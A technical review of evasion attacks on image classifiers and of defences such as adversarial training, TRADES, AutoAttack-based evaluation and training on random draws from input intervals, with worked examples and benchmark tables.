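# Interval-valued input perturbation and adversarial training as defences against evasion attacks on classifiers

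## Evasion attacks, perturbation budgets and three meanings of "attack-agnostic"

An evasion attack changes an input at the time of use so that a trained classifier gives it the wrong label. A classifier is a program that has learned from labelled examples to sort inputs into classes, for instance emails into spam and legitimate mail. In the best-known cases, the attack alters a photograph too little for people to notice but still changes the classifier's answer. One common defence is adversarial training, in which the developer generates such attacks during training and teaches the classifier the right answers to them. Interval methods instead replace each number in the input with a range around it, and they don't seem to require the developer to choose a particular attack. How well they protect the classifier depends a good deal on what counts as an attack and on what the attacker knows.

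Evasion attacks are older than deep learning. Biggio and Roli's *Wild Patterns* traces the field to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes to the text of a spam email could get it past a linear filter while leaving it readable. Interest grew sharply about ten years later, after two groups independently used gradients to find input changes that fooled neural networks.

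NIST (2026), the US standards agency, released a new draft of its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning on November 9, with comments open until December 18. The draft concentrates on attacks on AI agents, but it still sorts attacks by the stage of a system's life cycle and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The last final edition dates from March 2025. In it, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, class evasion as an integrity violation at the deployment stage: the attacker controls the test input and leaves the training data alone. (Tampering with the training data is poisoning, a different problem.)

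### The search for a mislabelled point

An input is a list of $d$ numbers, called features, $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$. For an image, these are pixel brightnesses, usually scaled from 0 to 1. A classifier $f$ with parameters $\theta$ maps $x$ to a label, and the correct label is $y$. The loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ grows as the classifier gives less support to the correct label. Training adjusts $\theta$ to lower the loss while the examples stay fixed.

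An attacker does the reverse, holding $\theta$ fixed and adjusting $x$ to raise the loss. To choose the adjustment, the attacker uses the gradient with respect to the input, $\nabla_x L$, whose $d$ entries give the rate at which the loss rises as each feature increases. The algorithm that finds gradients for training also finds this one, with about the same amount of computation.

Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, describe an evasion attack as a search for a perturbation $\delta$ that causes a mislabelling while staying small and leaving a valid input. With a fixed perturbation budget $\varepsilon$, the attacker wants

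$$f(x+\delta) \neq y, \qquad \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon, \qquad x + \delta \in [0,1]^d .$$

Other attacks have no fixed budget and search for the smallest $\delta$ that works. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) formulates the problem this way.

### Why the budget is a box

The subscript $p$ selects a norm, a way of measuring the size of $\delta$. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm the size is the largest change to any single feature, so a budget of $\varepsilon$ lets every feature move by up to $\varepsilon$, whatever the others do. The allowed inputs are then exactly those with

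$$x_i - \varepsilon \;\le\; x'_i \;\le\; x_i + \varepsilon \qquad \text{for every } i .$$

That is one interval per feature, and together the intervals form a box. Intervals are a natural choice for a defence because they already describe the set that the attacker may search.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a practical reason for the box. Digital images often store 8 bits per pixel and so discard any difference below 1/255 of the range. A classifier's output should not depend on differences that small.

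The other common norms don't separate by feature like this. The $\ell_2$ norm is straight-line distance, and the $\ell_1$ norm is the sum of the absolute changes. Under either, the features share one budget, so a larger change to one leaves less for the others. With two features and the same $\varepsilon$, the $\ell_\infty$ budget is a square, the $\ell_2$ budget is a disc inside it, and the $\ell_1$ budget is a diamond inside the disc. The gap grows with the number of features. An MNIST image (a handwritten digit, 28 by 28 pixels) has 784 features, so a corner of its box lies at an $\ell_2$ distance of $28\varepsilon$ from the centre and an $\ell_1$ distance of $784\varepsilon$. A value such as $\varepsilon = 0.1$ therefore means little unless the norm is given.

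A box also doesn't have to be symmetric. Biggio and Roli point to malware detectors that count the instructions in a program. An attacker can add instructions that never run, but removing working ones might break the malware, so those counts can only go up.

"Interval-valued input perturbation" has no single established meaning. A defender can sample from the intervals, drawing one random value per feature and training or classifying on the resulting point. A defender can also propagate the lower and upper ends of every interval through the network to bound all the outputs that inputs within the intervals can produce, as in the safety work that *Do we need entire training data for adversarial training?* (2023) cites.

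### One step, then many

Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the simplest gradient attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It moves every feature by the full $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

Take a linear classifier with two features. It computes the score $s = 2x_1 - x_2 - 0.15$ and answers "+" when $s$ is positive. The input $x = (0.5,\ 0.6)$ has the true label "+" and scores 0.25, so the classifier gets it right. With the usual logistic loss, $\log(1 + e^{-s})$ for a "+" example, the gradient at this point is about $(-0.88,\ 0.44)$, whose signs are $(-1, +1)$. A budget of $\varepsilon = 0.1$ gives

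$$x' = (0.5 - 0.1,\ \ 0.6 + 0.1) = (0.4,\ 0.7), \qquad s = 0.8 - 0.7 - 0.15 = -0.05 .$$

The answer is now "−". The score fell by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights, $0.1 \times 3 = 0.3$, which is the largest drop possible within the box. For a linear classifier, FGSM finds the worst point in the box in a single step. The result depends on the norm. With the same $\varepsilon$, the largest possible drop is about 0.22 under $\ell_2$ and 0.2 under $\ell_1$, and the classifier would still have answered correctly in both cases.

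An example with only two features understates the attack, because its effect grows with the number of features. Goodfellow and colleagues note that with $n$ features and weights of average magnitude $m$, the score can move by $\varepsilon m n$ even though no single feature moves by more than $\varepsilon$. They tried this on a logistic regression that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% on clean images to 99% after FGSM with $\varepsilon = 0.25$.

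In a deep network the slopes change as the input moves, so one big step can overshoot or head the wrong way. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient each time. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, who also train on the points it finds, use the form

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^{t} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big).$$

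The projection $\Pi$ moves any point that has left the allowed set back into it. For a box, this means clipping each feature that has passed an end of its interval back to that end. In the two-feature example with $\alpha = 0.04$, the second step reaches $(0.42,\ 0.68)$, where the score is still positive at 0.01. The third step would reach $(0.38,\ 0.72)$, but clipping moves it to $(0.4,\ 0.7)$, the corner that FGSM found.

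When the classifier is a deep network, PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst point in the box. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points in the box around each of five test images, and for each image the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjecture that no attack relying on gradients alone will do much better, but accept that PGD could miss isolated points with a much higher loss. The evidence supports using PGD as a serious test, but does not prove that it finds the worst point.

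### What the attacker knows

FGSM and PGD are white-box attacks because they need the network's gradients. Vassilev and colleagues define a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. A black-box attacker knows almost nothing about how the model works but can send it inputs and see the outputs. The attacker can estimate the gradient if the outputs include confidence scores, but has to search along the boundary between classes if they are only labels. Neither restriction protects the model much, since recent methods typically succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries. Grey-box attackers fall in between and may, for example, know the architecture but not the parameters.

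A transfer attack does not need the target's gradients. The attacker trains a substitute model, runs a white-box attack on it, and sends the resulting input to the target. This often works because models trained for the same task tend to have similar decision boundaries.

Papers use "black-box" inconsistently. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) counts attackers with a substitute model as black-box, while Biggio and Roli call such attackers grey-box if they know which features the target uses. Biggio and Roli also doubt that a "zero-knowledge" attacker exists. Anyone attacking an image classifier knows that the inputs are pixels and has a fair idea of what the training images looked like.

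An adaptive attacker knows the defence and designs the attack around it. Vassilev and colleagues include this in their white-box category, but it deserves its own name, because a tester can have every parameter of a network and still run a standard attack that the defence happens to disrupt. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a checklist for testers, treats an evaluation as severely flawed if it doesn't assume an attacker who knows how the defence works. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) showed why in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* by breaking thirteen published defences, although the researchers who proposed them had attempted adaptive tests.

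### Three accuracies

Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs that the classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly after a named attack with a named budget. *Conflicting Interactions Among Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models* (2022) writes it as an ordinary accuracy computed on perturbed inputs, which for a test set $D$ comes to

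$$\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y) \in D} \mathbb{1}\big[f(x + \delta_x) = y\big],$$

where $\delta_x$ is whatever perturbation the attack found for $x$, and the bracket counts 1 if the label is right and 0 if it is wrong. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs for which someone has proved that the label is correct at every point within the budget.

The true robustness of a classifier, the share of inputs with no mislabelled point anywhere in the box, is usually unknown. The measured quantities bracket it:

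$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; \text{true robustness} \;\le\; \text{robust accuracy}.$$

Certified accuracy may be too low because a proof can fail on a safe input, and robust accuracy may be too high because an attack can miss a mislabelled point. In the two-feature example, the mislabelled region fills only 1/64 of the box, so a tester who tried one random point would miss it 63 times out of 64 and record the input as robust.

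Poorly implemented attacks cause the same error in practice. Cinà and colleagues benchmarked 102 attacks and scored each by how close it came to the best result any of them achieved. On the same dataset of small colour images, one self-tuning variant of PGD scored 90.9% in one software library and 26% in another. The two versions have the same name, and a developer who used the weaker one would report a higher robust accuracy for the same network.

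Some of these failures can be detected by varying the perturbation budget. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends checking that a larger budget always lets the attack succeed more often, and that accuracy drops to random guessing once the distortion is very large. If either check fails, the attack is probably broken. Biggio and Roli prefer to plot accuracy over a range of attack strengths, because the classifier that is most accurate on clean inputs may do worse than others as soon as the budget grows.

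### What "attack-agnostic" can mean

An attack-agnostic defence doesn't depend on a particular attack algorithm. The claim can be about the network's training, its test results, or a proof of its robustness, and evidence for one of these is often weak evidence for the others.

As a claim about training, "attack-agnostic" means that training used no attacks. Sampling from intervals qualifies, and so does adding any other random noise. The advantage is that a network trained without FGSM examples can't have overfitted to them. But being attack-agnostic in this sense doesn't establish how the trained network will behave under attack.

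As a claim about testing, "attack-agnostic" means that the defence held against several different attacks. This is evidence of robustness, but its strength depends on which attacks the testers chose and whether any of them was adaptive. Thirteen defences had roughly this kind of evidence before Tramèr and colleagues broke them with adaptive attacks.

As a claim about proof, "attack-agnostic" means that the classifier's label is provably correct for every perturbation in a stated set. The attacker's choice of algorithm then makes no difference, because any perturbation it returns is in the set. Mądry and colleagues had this goal in mind when they contrasted a guarantee against every allowed perturbation with defences against "specific known attacks". If the highest loss in the set is small, no allowed attack can succeed. However, PGD finds only a lower bound on that maximum, so a low loss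 under PGD is a test result rather than a proof.

Goodfellow and colleagues ran an experiment in which the training claim holds and the proof claim fails. They trained networks on MNIST digits with random noise added to every pixel, and used no attack during training. In one version each pixel moved by either $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$, chosen at random, and in the other it moved by an amount drawn uniformly from the interval between them. FGSM, a one-step attack, then produced error rates of 86.2% and 90.4%, and the networks' average confidence was above 97%. The same kind of network with ordinary training had an error rate of 89.4%, so the noise gave almost no protection. A guarantee for an input fails if even one perturbed version of it is mislabelled, and FGSM found such a version for almost nine inputs in ten.

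Even a proof of robustness is attack-agnostic only for the set of perturbations it covers. Vassilev and colleagues argue that a defence should be judged by how it handles unforeseen attacks as well as existing ones, a point highlighted in SC Media's *NIST releases new AI attack taxonomy with expanded GenAI section*. A certificate for a box covers any new algorithm that searches the box, but an unforeseen attack might also make changes that fall outside it. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial detector of phishing webpages, where researchers examined 4,600 samples that the image classifier had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred the images without using gradients, and such edits can change individual pixels by much more than a small $\varepsilon$ allows.

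## How adversarial training works and where it stands

The standard form of adversarial training comes from Mądry and colleagues, who published it in 2017. They first fix a set $S$ of allowed perturbations, in their case the $\ell_\infty$ box, and then look for the parameters that make the worst loss in that set as low as possible on average:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

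The inner maximisation is the attacker's search, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training on the points that search finds. The formula specifies the set $S$ but no attack algorithm. Exact maximisation is infeasible for a large network, so the developer uses the worst point that some attack can find. The result depends on the norm and budget that define $S$, and on how good the inner attack is.

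### The training loop

For each batch of training examples, the loop goes like this:

1. Move each input to a random point in its box.
2. Hold the parameters fixed and run PGD from there. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues took seven steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255.
3. Compute the loss at the final point, using the original label.
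4. Adjust the parameters to lower that loss, throw the perturbed inputs away, and take the next batch.

The attack has to run afresh each time, because the parameters have changed and the worst point may have moved.

In the two-feature example from the previous section, the inner attack ends at the corner $(0.4,\ 0.7)$, where the score is −0.05. The outer step treats that corner as a "+" example. With a learning rate of 0.1, one gradient step on the weights and the constant raises the score there to about 0.03. That corner is still the lowest-scoring point in the box, so the classifier now classifies every point in the box correctly.

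Step 4 may not lower the worst-case loss, because changing the parameters also moves the worst point. By Danskin's theorem, it does lower that loss if the loss is smooth and the inner search has found a true maximum. Neither condition holds here, because common network units put kinks in the loss and PGD only approximates the maximum. Mądry and colleagues used the method anyway, and the loss on attacked examples fell steadily in their experiments.

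Adversarial training takes much more computation than ordinary training, which needs one forward and backward pass per batch. Seven PGD steps add seven more passes, making the total about eight times as much, or eleven times with ten steps. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) puts the typical slowdown at more than ten times.

Adversarial training also needs a bigger network than ordinary training. When Mądry and colleagues ran PGD training on very small networks, they assigned every input to the same class, although ordinary training of the same networks worked. A boundary that keeps the whole box around each training point on the correct side has to be more complicated than one that only separates the points.

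### TRADES and its trade-off term

Zhang and colleagues proposed the best-known variant, TRADES. They start from the observation that a classifier can fail on an input in two ways. Either it mislabels the clean input, or it labels the clean input correctly but has a decision boundary within $\varepsilon$ of it. The robust error is exactly the sum of the two:

$$R_{\text{rob}} = R_{\text{nat}} + R_{\text{bdy}} .$$

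TRADES gives each part its own term in the loss. Write $p(x)$ for the class probabilities that the network outputs and $\ell$ for a loss that compares them with a target. The objective is then

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\ell\big(p(x), y\big) + \frac{1}{\lambda} \max_{\|x'-x\| \le \varepsilon} \ell\big(p(x), p(x')\big)\Big].$$

The first term rewards correct answers on clean inputs. The second penalises any change in the output as the input moves through the box, whether or not the original output was correct. This penalty pushes the decision boundary away from the data. The inner attack therefore searches for the $x'$ whose output differs most from that of $x$. It can't start at $x$, where the difference is smallest and the gradient is zero, so the algorithm first adds a tiny amount of random noise.

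The weight $1/\lambda$ controls the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues raised it from 0.1 to 1 for a ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy rose by 18 points and clean accuracy fell by 4. Raising it from 1 to 5 increased robust accuracy by only 6 more points, to 50.6%, and lowered clean accuracy by another 5, to 81.7%. On the easier MNIST digits, clean accuracy hardly changed.

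For some possible data distributions, clean accuracy and robustness necessarily conflict. Zhang and colleagues give the example of inputs spread along a line, with the correct label switching every $\varepsilon$. A classifier that gets every clean input right has a boundary within reach of every point, so an attacker can always fool it. A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong half the time, but attacks cannot increase its error rate. Real photographs may not be arranged like this, and later gains from additional training data suggest that much of the lost clean accuracy is recoverable.

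Zhang and colleagues also tested an earlier method that penalises changes in the output but picks $x'$ by adding random Gaussian noise instead of by running an attack. Its accuracy was 94.64% on clean inputs and 0.15% under 20-step PGD, compared with 84.92% and 56.61% for TRADES. Most of the robustness of TRADES therefore seems to come from using an attack to choose $x'$.

### AutoAttack and minimum-norm ensembles

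Most current papers measure robust accuracy with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks run one after another. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their step sizes automatically, one using the usual cross-entropy loss and the other a loss based on differences between the network's raw class scores. The third, Fast Adaptive Boundary, searches for the nearest point across the decision boundary. The fourth, Square, uses no gradients and changes square patches of the image at random, keeping the changes that help the attack. An input counts as robust only if the network classifies it correctly under all four attacks. The tester has nothing to tune, so poor tuning cannot accidentally weaken the attacks.

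RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack. According to *VanillaBench* (2026), it lists 98 CIFAR-10 networks published between 2018 and 2024 for the $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255. Some papers run only part of the test. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) used three of AutoAttack's four attacks on a quarter of the test images, and its accuracies were about half a percentage point above the leaderboard's.

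Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, object to relying on a single perturbation budget, much as Biggio and Roli did. When they reran AutoAttack over a range of $\ell_2$ budgets, 17 of their 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved by at least five places in the ranking. They also point out that AutoAttack doesn't show how far its result is from the worst case, and that a tester can't trade time for precision.

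Their alternative is an ensemble of minimum-norm attacks, which look for the smallest perturbation that fools the network. For each image, the tester keeps the smallest perturbation found by any of the attacks. The robust accuracy at a budget $\varepsilon$ is the share of images whose smallest perturbation is larger than $\varepsilon$, so one run gives the robust accuracy at every budget. To choose the attacks, Scionis and colleagues extend the optimality score that Cinà and colleagues used to compare attacks one at a time, and divide a fixed number of queries among the attacks that add most to the ensemble.

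At the usual budgets under $\ell_2$, the largest ensemble found accuracies 1.5 points lower than AutoAttack's, on average over 13 networks not used to choose the attacks. Under $\ell_\infty$, AutoAttack was still stronger by 0.2 points, so the $\ell_\infty$ figures below would hardly change, though the case for reporting a curve still stands. All the ensemble's attacks rely on gradients, so a defence that obscures its gradients could look better than it is. AutoAttack partly avoids this problem.

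### One-step training and catastrophic overfitting

The inner attack takes up most of the computation, so replacing PGD with FGSM reduces the number of passes per batch from eight to two. However, this can cause catastrophic overfitting, in which the network becomes robust to the one-step attack but loses its robustness to multi-step attacks.

Training on FGSM's points lowers the loss at the end of its single jump but doesn't constrain the loss along the way. Suppose the loss climbs from 0.2 at the input to 3 halfway along and falls back to 0.1 at the end. FGSM checks only the end, so the example looks safe, while PGD with smaller steps finds the peak. Mądry and colleagues saw this with large budgets, where their FGSM-trained networks overfitted to the narrow set of points that the attack produces and showed no robustness to PGD. With small budgets, the loss is often close to a straight line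 across the box, so the two attacks find similar points.

*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports results for both cases on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. It compares ten-step PGD training with N-FGSM, a faster method that adds noise to the input before taking a single step. At 8/255, N-FGSM training kept 22.68% accuracy under AutoAttack, about a point less than the 23.78% from PGD training. At 32/255, N-FGSM training fell to 0.00% and PGD training kept 4.13%. A regulariser designed to prevent the collapse raised one-step training to 3.46%, though neither of these last two figures is high enough to be of much use.

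### New attacks within the same budget

PGD training generally protects against attacks not used in training, provided they stay inside the same box, whereas FGSM training with a large budget does not. Critics often say that adversarial training as a whole protects only against the attacks used in training, and this criticism is a large part of the appeal of an attack-agnostic alternative such as interval sampling.

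Mądry and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 network on seven-step PGD. It classified 50.0% of test images correctly under that attack and 45.8% under 20-step PGD. Accuracy was 46.8% under PGD with its loss function replaced by Carlini and Wagner's, and at least 64.2% under transfer attacks from an independently trained copy of the network. The TRADES network, trained on ten-step attacks, classified 56.6% correctly under 20 steps and 56.4% under 1,000. Its accuracy was 61.4% under DeepFool, an attack that uses a quite different method.

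AutoAttack is a harder test than PGD. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, 2026) reports averages of clean and attacked accuracy for the same networks under several attacks. Its figures imply that accuracy is about 4.4 percentage points lower under AutoAttack than under 20-step PGD. This gap is a reason to distrust papers that report only PGD, but networks that were not trained against AutoAttack still classify more than half of the test images correctly under it.

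Adversarial training also protects against attackers who want to change how confident the network is, perhaps to flood human reviewers with doubtful cases or to slip a doubtful case past them. In *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024) estimated the range of uncertainty values that such an attacker could reach for each input within the budget. They found, in theory and in tests on RobustBench networks, that adversarial training narrows this range without any defence designed specifically against these attacks.

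This is roughly what one would expect from the min-max objective, since training has lowered the loss at the worst points PGD could find in the box. A guarantee would need an upper bound on the loss, like the one used in certified training with interval propagation.

### New norms and new kinds of change

Adversarially trained networks are much less robust to perturbations outside the set used in training. Scionis and colleagues used AutoAttack to test networks trained under one norm against attacks under others, using 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The perturbation budgets were 8/255 for $\ell_\infty$, 0.5 for $\ell_2$ and 12 for $\ell_1$.

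| Norm used in training | Accuracy under $\ell_\infty$ | Accuracy under $\ell_2$ | Accuracy under $\ell_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ (ResNet-18) | 57.6% | 65.7% | 5.3% |
| $\ell_2$ (ResNet-18) | 44.1% | 77.1% | 43.1% |
| $\ell_1$ | 35.5% | 62.2% | 52.0% |
| $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ together | 35.5% | 58.9% | 41.3% |
| $\ell_0$ (number of changed pixels) | 0.0% | 7.4% | 0.2% |

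The first two rows are the fairest comparison, because the two networks share an architecture and come from the same research group. Training on the box carried over well to $\ell_2$ but gave almost no robustness under $\ell_1$. A second $\ell_\infty$-trained network had the same problem, with 51.0% under $\ell_\infty$, 59.3% under $\ell_2$ and 4.7% under $\ell_1$. Greater $\ell_\infty$ robustness doesn't fix this either, since one of the strongest networks in the pool reached 67.8% under $\ell_\infty$ but only 11.3% under $\ell_1$.

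The shapes of the sets probably explain a good deal of this. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and the training box lets each of them change by about 0.03. An $\ell_1$ budget of 12 lets the attacker change twelve values from 0 to 1 and leave the rest alone. Each of those changes is about 32 times larger than the box allows, and the resulting image is a straight-line distance of about 3.5 from the original, twice as far as a corner of the box. An $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5 allows a straight-line distance of only 0.5.

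A developer can train on several norms at once, as in the fourth row, and get some protection against each. The network in that row is weaker under $\ell_\infty$ than the networks trained on a single norm, but they also differ in architecture and training, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap comes from training on several norms. The developer also still has to choose the norms in advance. *Auto-ART* (2026), an automated testing tool, reports an average worst-case gap of 23.5 points across norms for ten networks from the leaderboard.

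Rotations, shifts and deformations are even further from the box. Moving an image sideways by one pixel changes values along every sharp edge by far more than 8/255, and the standard objective doesn't cover such changes. Ordinary image damage is less of a problem. Sournac and colleagues tested networks on 15 kinds of corruption, including blur, noise and simulated weather. Networks trained with plain adversarial training averaged 76.1% accuracy, compared with 85.1% on clean images. But those corruptions weren't chosen to fool the network, so the result doesn't show how well it would withstand an attacker who chooses them for that purpose.

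### Current results on CIFAR-10

Sournac and colleagues fixed the architecture, data and training time in their benchmark, which makes it useful for seeing what the training method itself contributes. The table gives their July 2026 results at $\varepsilon = 8/255$ with basic data augmentation, averaged over three runs. PreActResNet-18 is a moderate-sized network, and WideResNet-34-10 is deeper and much wider.

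| Training method | PreActResNet-18, clean | PreActResNet-18, AutoAttack | WideResNet-34-10, clean | WideResNet-34-10, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 81.85% | 48.12% | 85.11% | 51.63% |
| Plain, with AWP | 80.86% | 49.69% | 85.28% | 53.57% |
| TRADES | 82.98% | 49.18% | 84.53% | 52.92% |
| TRADES with AWP | 82.01% | 51.26% | 84.89% | 55.85% |
| IKL-AT | 80.09% | 50.94% | 85.04% | 56.18% |
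| Evidential (EV-AT) | 84.16% | 50.90% | 88.16% | 55.38% |

Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) perturbs the network's weights as well as its inputs during training. IKL-AT modifies how TRADES compares the clean and attacked outputs. The figures look reliable; *Robust Alignment* (2026), for instance, reports 81.11% clean and 50.09% robust accuracy for AWP on PreActResNet-18, within half a point of the second row.

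EV-AT, proposed by Sournac and colleagues, makes the network output an amount of evidence for each class instead of ordinary scores. Each class's share of the evidence gives its probability, and the total measures confidence. The inner attack searches for the point in the box that distorts this evidence most, and the outer step fits the clean label while penalising the distortion. In the table, EV-AT has the best clean accuracy on both networks but not the best AutoAttack accuracy on either, so its advantage is in the combination of the two.

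AWP also contributes to EV-AT's robustness. In a separate test with stronger data augmentation, removing AWP cut accuracy under AutoAttack from 56.15% to 49.97% and left clean accuracy unchanged at about 87%. The reported attacks, PGD and AutoAttack, were not designed to target the evidence outputs, so I would treat the robust accuracy figures as less settled than those for the older methods.

Sournac and colleagues also found that higher robust accuracy doesn't reliably make a network better at flagging its own mistakes. Under AutoAttack, at a 5% risk level, TRADES with AWP could answer only 26% of inputs and IKL-AT 23%. This is compatible with the findings of Ledda and colleagues, who measured how far an attacker can change a network's uncertainty, not whether its wrong answers are the uncertain ones.

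More data helps more than any change in the table. The second term of TRADES doesn't use the correct label, so a developer can compute it on unlabelled images. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) combines TRADES with robust self-training, in which an ordinary classifier labels the additional images and the robust network then trains on all the images. Later work produced the additional images with generative models. In the March 2026 leaderboard figures that *Auto-ART* lists, a WideResNet-28-10 that Gowal and colleagues trained with generated images has 87.50% clean and 63.38% robust accuracy. Its robust accuracy is about seven points higher than that of the best WideResNet-34-10 in the table, even though it is a shallower network.

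Additional data has also nearly closed the gap in clean accuracy. Another WideResNet-28-10 on the same list reaches 93.69% clean accuracy but only 63.89% robust accuracy. The ordinarily trained WideResNet-34-10 of Zhang and colleagues reaches 95.29% clean accuracy. Smaller improvements in robustness still tend to reduce clean accuracy. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) adds a module to adversarially trained networks that raises ResNet-18's accuracy under a combination of attacks by 4.99 points but modestly lowers its clean accuracy.

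In June 2026 the top CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench was a very large WideResNet-94-16 by Bartoldson and colleagues, who had reported about 74% accuracy under AutoAttack in 2024. The network therefore misclassifies about one in four small photographs when attacked with perturbations most people wouldn't notice. On ImageNet, which has larger photographs and a thousand classes, the best of the ten networks that Scionis and colleagues tested kept 53.9% accuracy under attack, with the limit on perturbation size halved.

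## Training on random draws from intervals

Interval sampling trains the classifier on random draws from intervals instead of running an attack to generate examples, as adversarial training does. A random draw takes almost no computation. Researchers have built the intervals in two ways, and the two kinds of interval respond quite differently when an attacker changes the input.

A centred interval extends equally far on both sides of the current value:

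$$x'_i = x_i + u_i, \qquad u_i \sim U(-r,\ r).$$

This is ordinary uniform noise with half-width $r$. The alternative is a fixed grid. The developer divides the range of possible values into cells before training, then replaces each value with a draw from the cell that contains it:

$$x'_i \sim U\big(\mathrm{cell}(x_i)\big).$$

If an attacker adds 8 to a pixel with the value 75 on a scale from 0 to 255, the centred interval with $r = 8$ moves from $[67, 83]$ to $[75, 91]$, and the average draw also rises by 8. A grid of five cells removes changes within a cell. Since 75 and 83 both lie in $[52, 102]$, the draw still comes from the same interval. But the grid magnifies changes that cross a cell edge. Moving a pixel from 100 to 108 puts it in the next cell, $[103, 153]$, and raises the average draw from 77 to 128.

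The methods with names closest to "interval-valued perturbation" are different from it. Sadeghi, de Angelis and Patelli (2019), in *Efficient training of interval Neural Networks for imprecise training data*, trained networks whose predictions are intervals, which is closer to interval propagation. The "interval pattern" in *Adaptative Perturbation Patterns* (2022) changes features at random within their valid ranges, but it does so to generate realistic adversarial examples for intrusion detection.

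### Noise around each value

Goodfellow and colleagues found in 2014 that uniform noise did almost nothing to protect their MNIST networks from FGSM. Later researchers reported much better results from similar methods.

In *Bamboo*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) proposed augmenting the training data with points from a ball around each example. This is closely related to interval sampling, which uses a box instead. They describe the method as making no "hypothesis on the attacking algorithms" and report better results than earlier adversarial training methods "with the same amount of data points". That condition could well favour Bamboo, because adversarial training relies on new points for every batch, and a fixed number of points may prevent this.

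Claims about augmentation warrant some caution. Eghbal-zadeh, Zellinger and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Data Augmentation for Adversarial Robustness*, retested five newer methods, such as blending two images or cutting out a patch, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Earlier papers had credited several of these methods with improving robustness, but had always combined them with classical augmentations like flipping and rotation. Used alone, they made robustness worse. The five did not include random noise around each example, so the result doesn't refute Bamboo, but it shows how easily a gain can be credited to the wrong part of a training procedure.

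The most informative experiments on centred intervals come from Chernyak, Raj and colleagues (2021), in *Constant Random Perturbations Provide Adversarial Robustness with Minimal Effect on Accuracy*. They want a low average loss over the box around each example,

$$\mathbb{E}_{u}\big[L(\theta, x+u, y)\big],$$

where adversarial training wants a low maximum. They estimate this average from ten random draws per image. Unusually, they make the draws once, before training starts, and then reuse the same ten noisy copies in every epoch (an epoch is one pass through the training set). For CIFAR-10, they drew from an interval of ±16/255, twice the attack budget, and trained a WideResNet-28-10 for 700 epochs.

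The comparison between fixed and fresh draws is striking:

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.79% | 46.38% | 0.30% | 0.07% |
| Uniform noise, fresh each epoch | 95.17% | 51.61% | 8.19% | 4.23% |
| Gaussian noise, fresh each epoch | 96.11% | 58.41% | 2.78% | 0.57% |
| Clean images plus fresh Gaussian noise | 95.00% | 62.00% | 25.54% | 20.30% |
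| Ten fixed uniform draws, mean of five networks | 91.56% | 64.09% | 46.41% | 40.76% |
| PGD adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.30% | 56.1% | 45.80% | 45.05% |

(The paper prints the same 4.23% for a network trained on clean images plus fresh uniform noise, although that network did much better under 20 steps. One of the two figures is probably a copying slip.)

Fixed noise apparently gave a lot of protection against a long PGD attack, while fresh noise gave little. This is hard to reconcile with the stated aim of lowering the average loss over the box, because fresh noise should give a much better estimate of that average. Over 700 epochs, a network trains on hundreds of different draws from each box with fresh noise, but only ten with fixed noise. Chernyak and colleagues suggest that the loss varies too much during training when the network almost never trains on the same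 example twice. Alternatively, the network with fixed noise may memorise its ten copies, which would flatten the loss around them and leave PGD with poor gradients.

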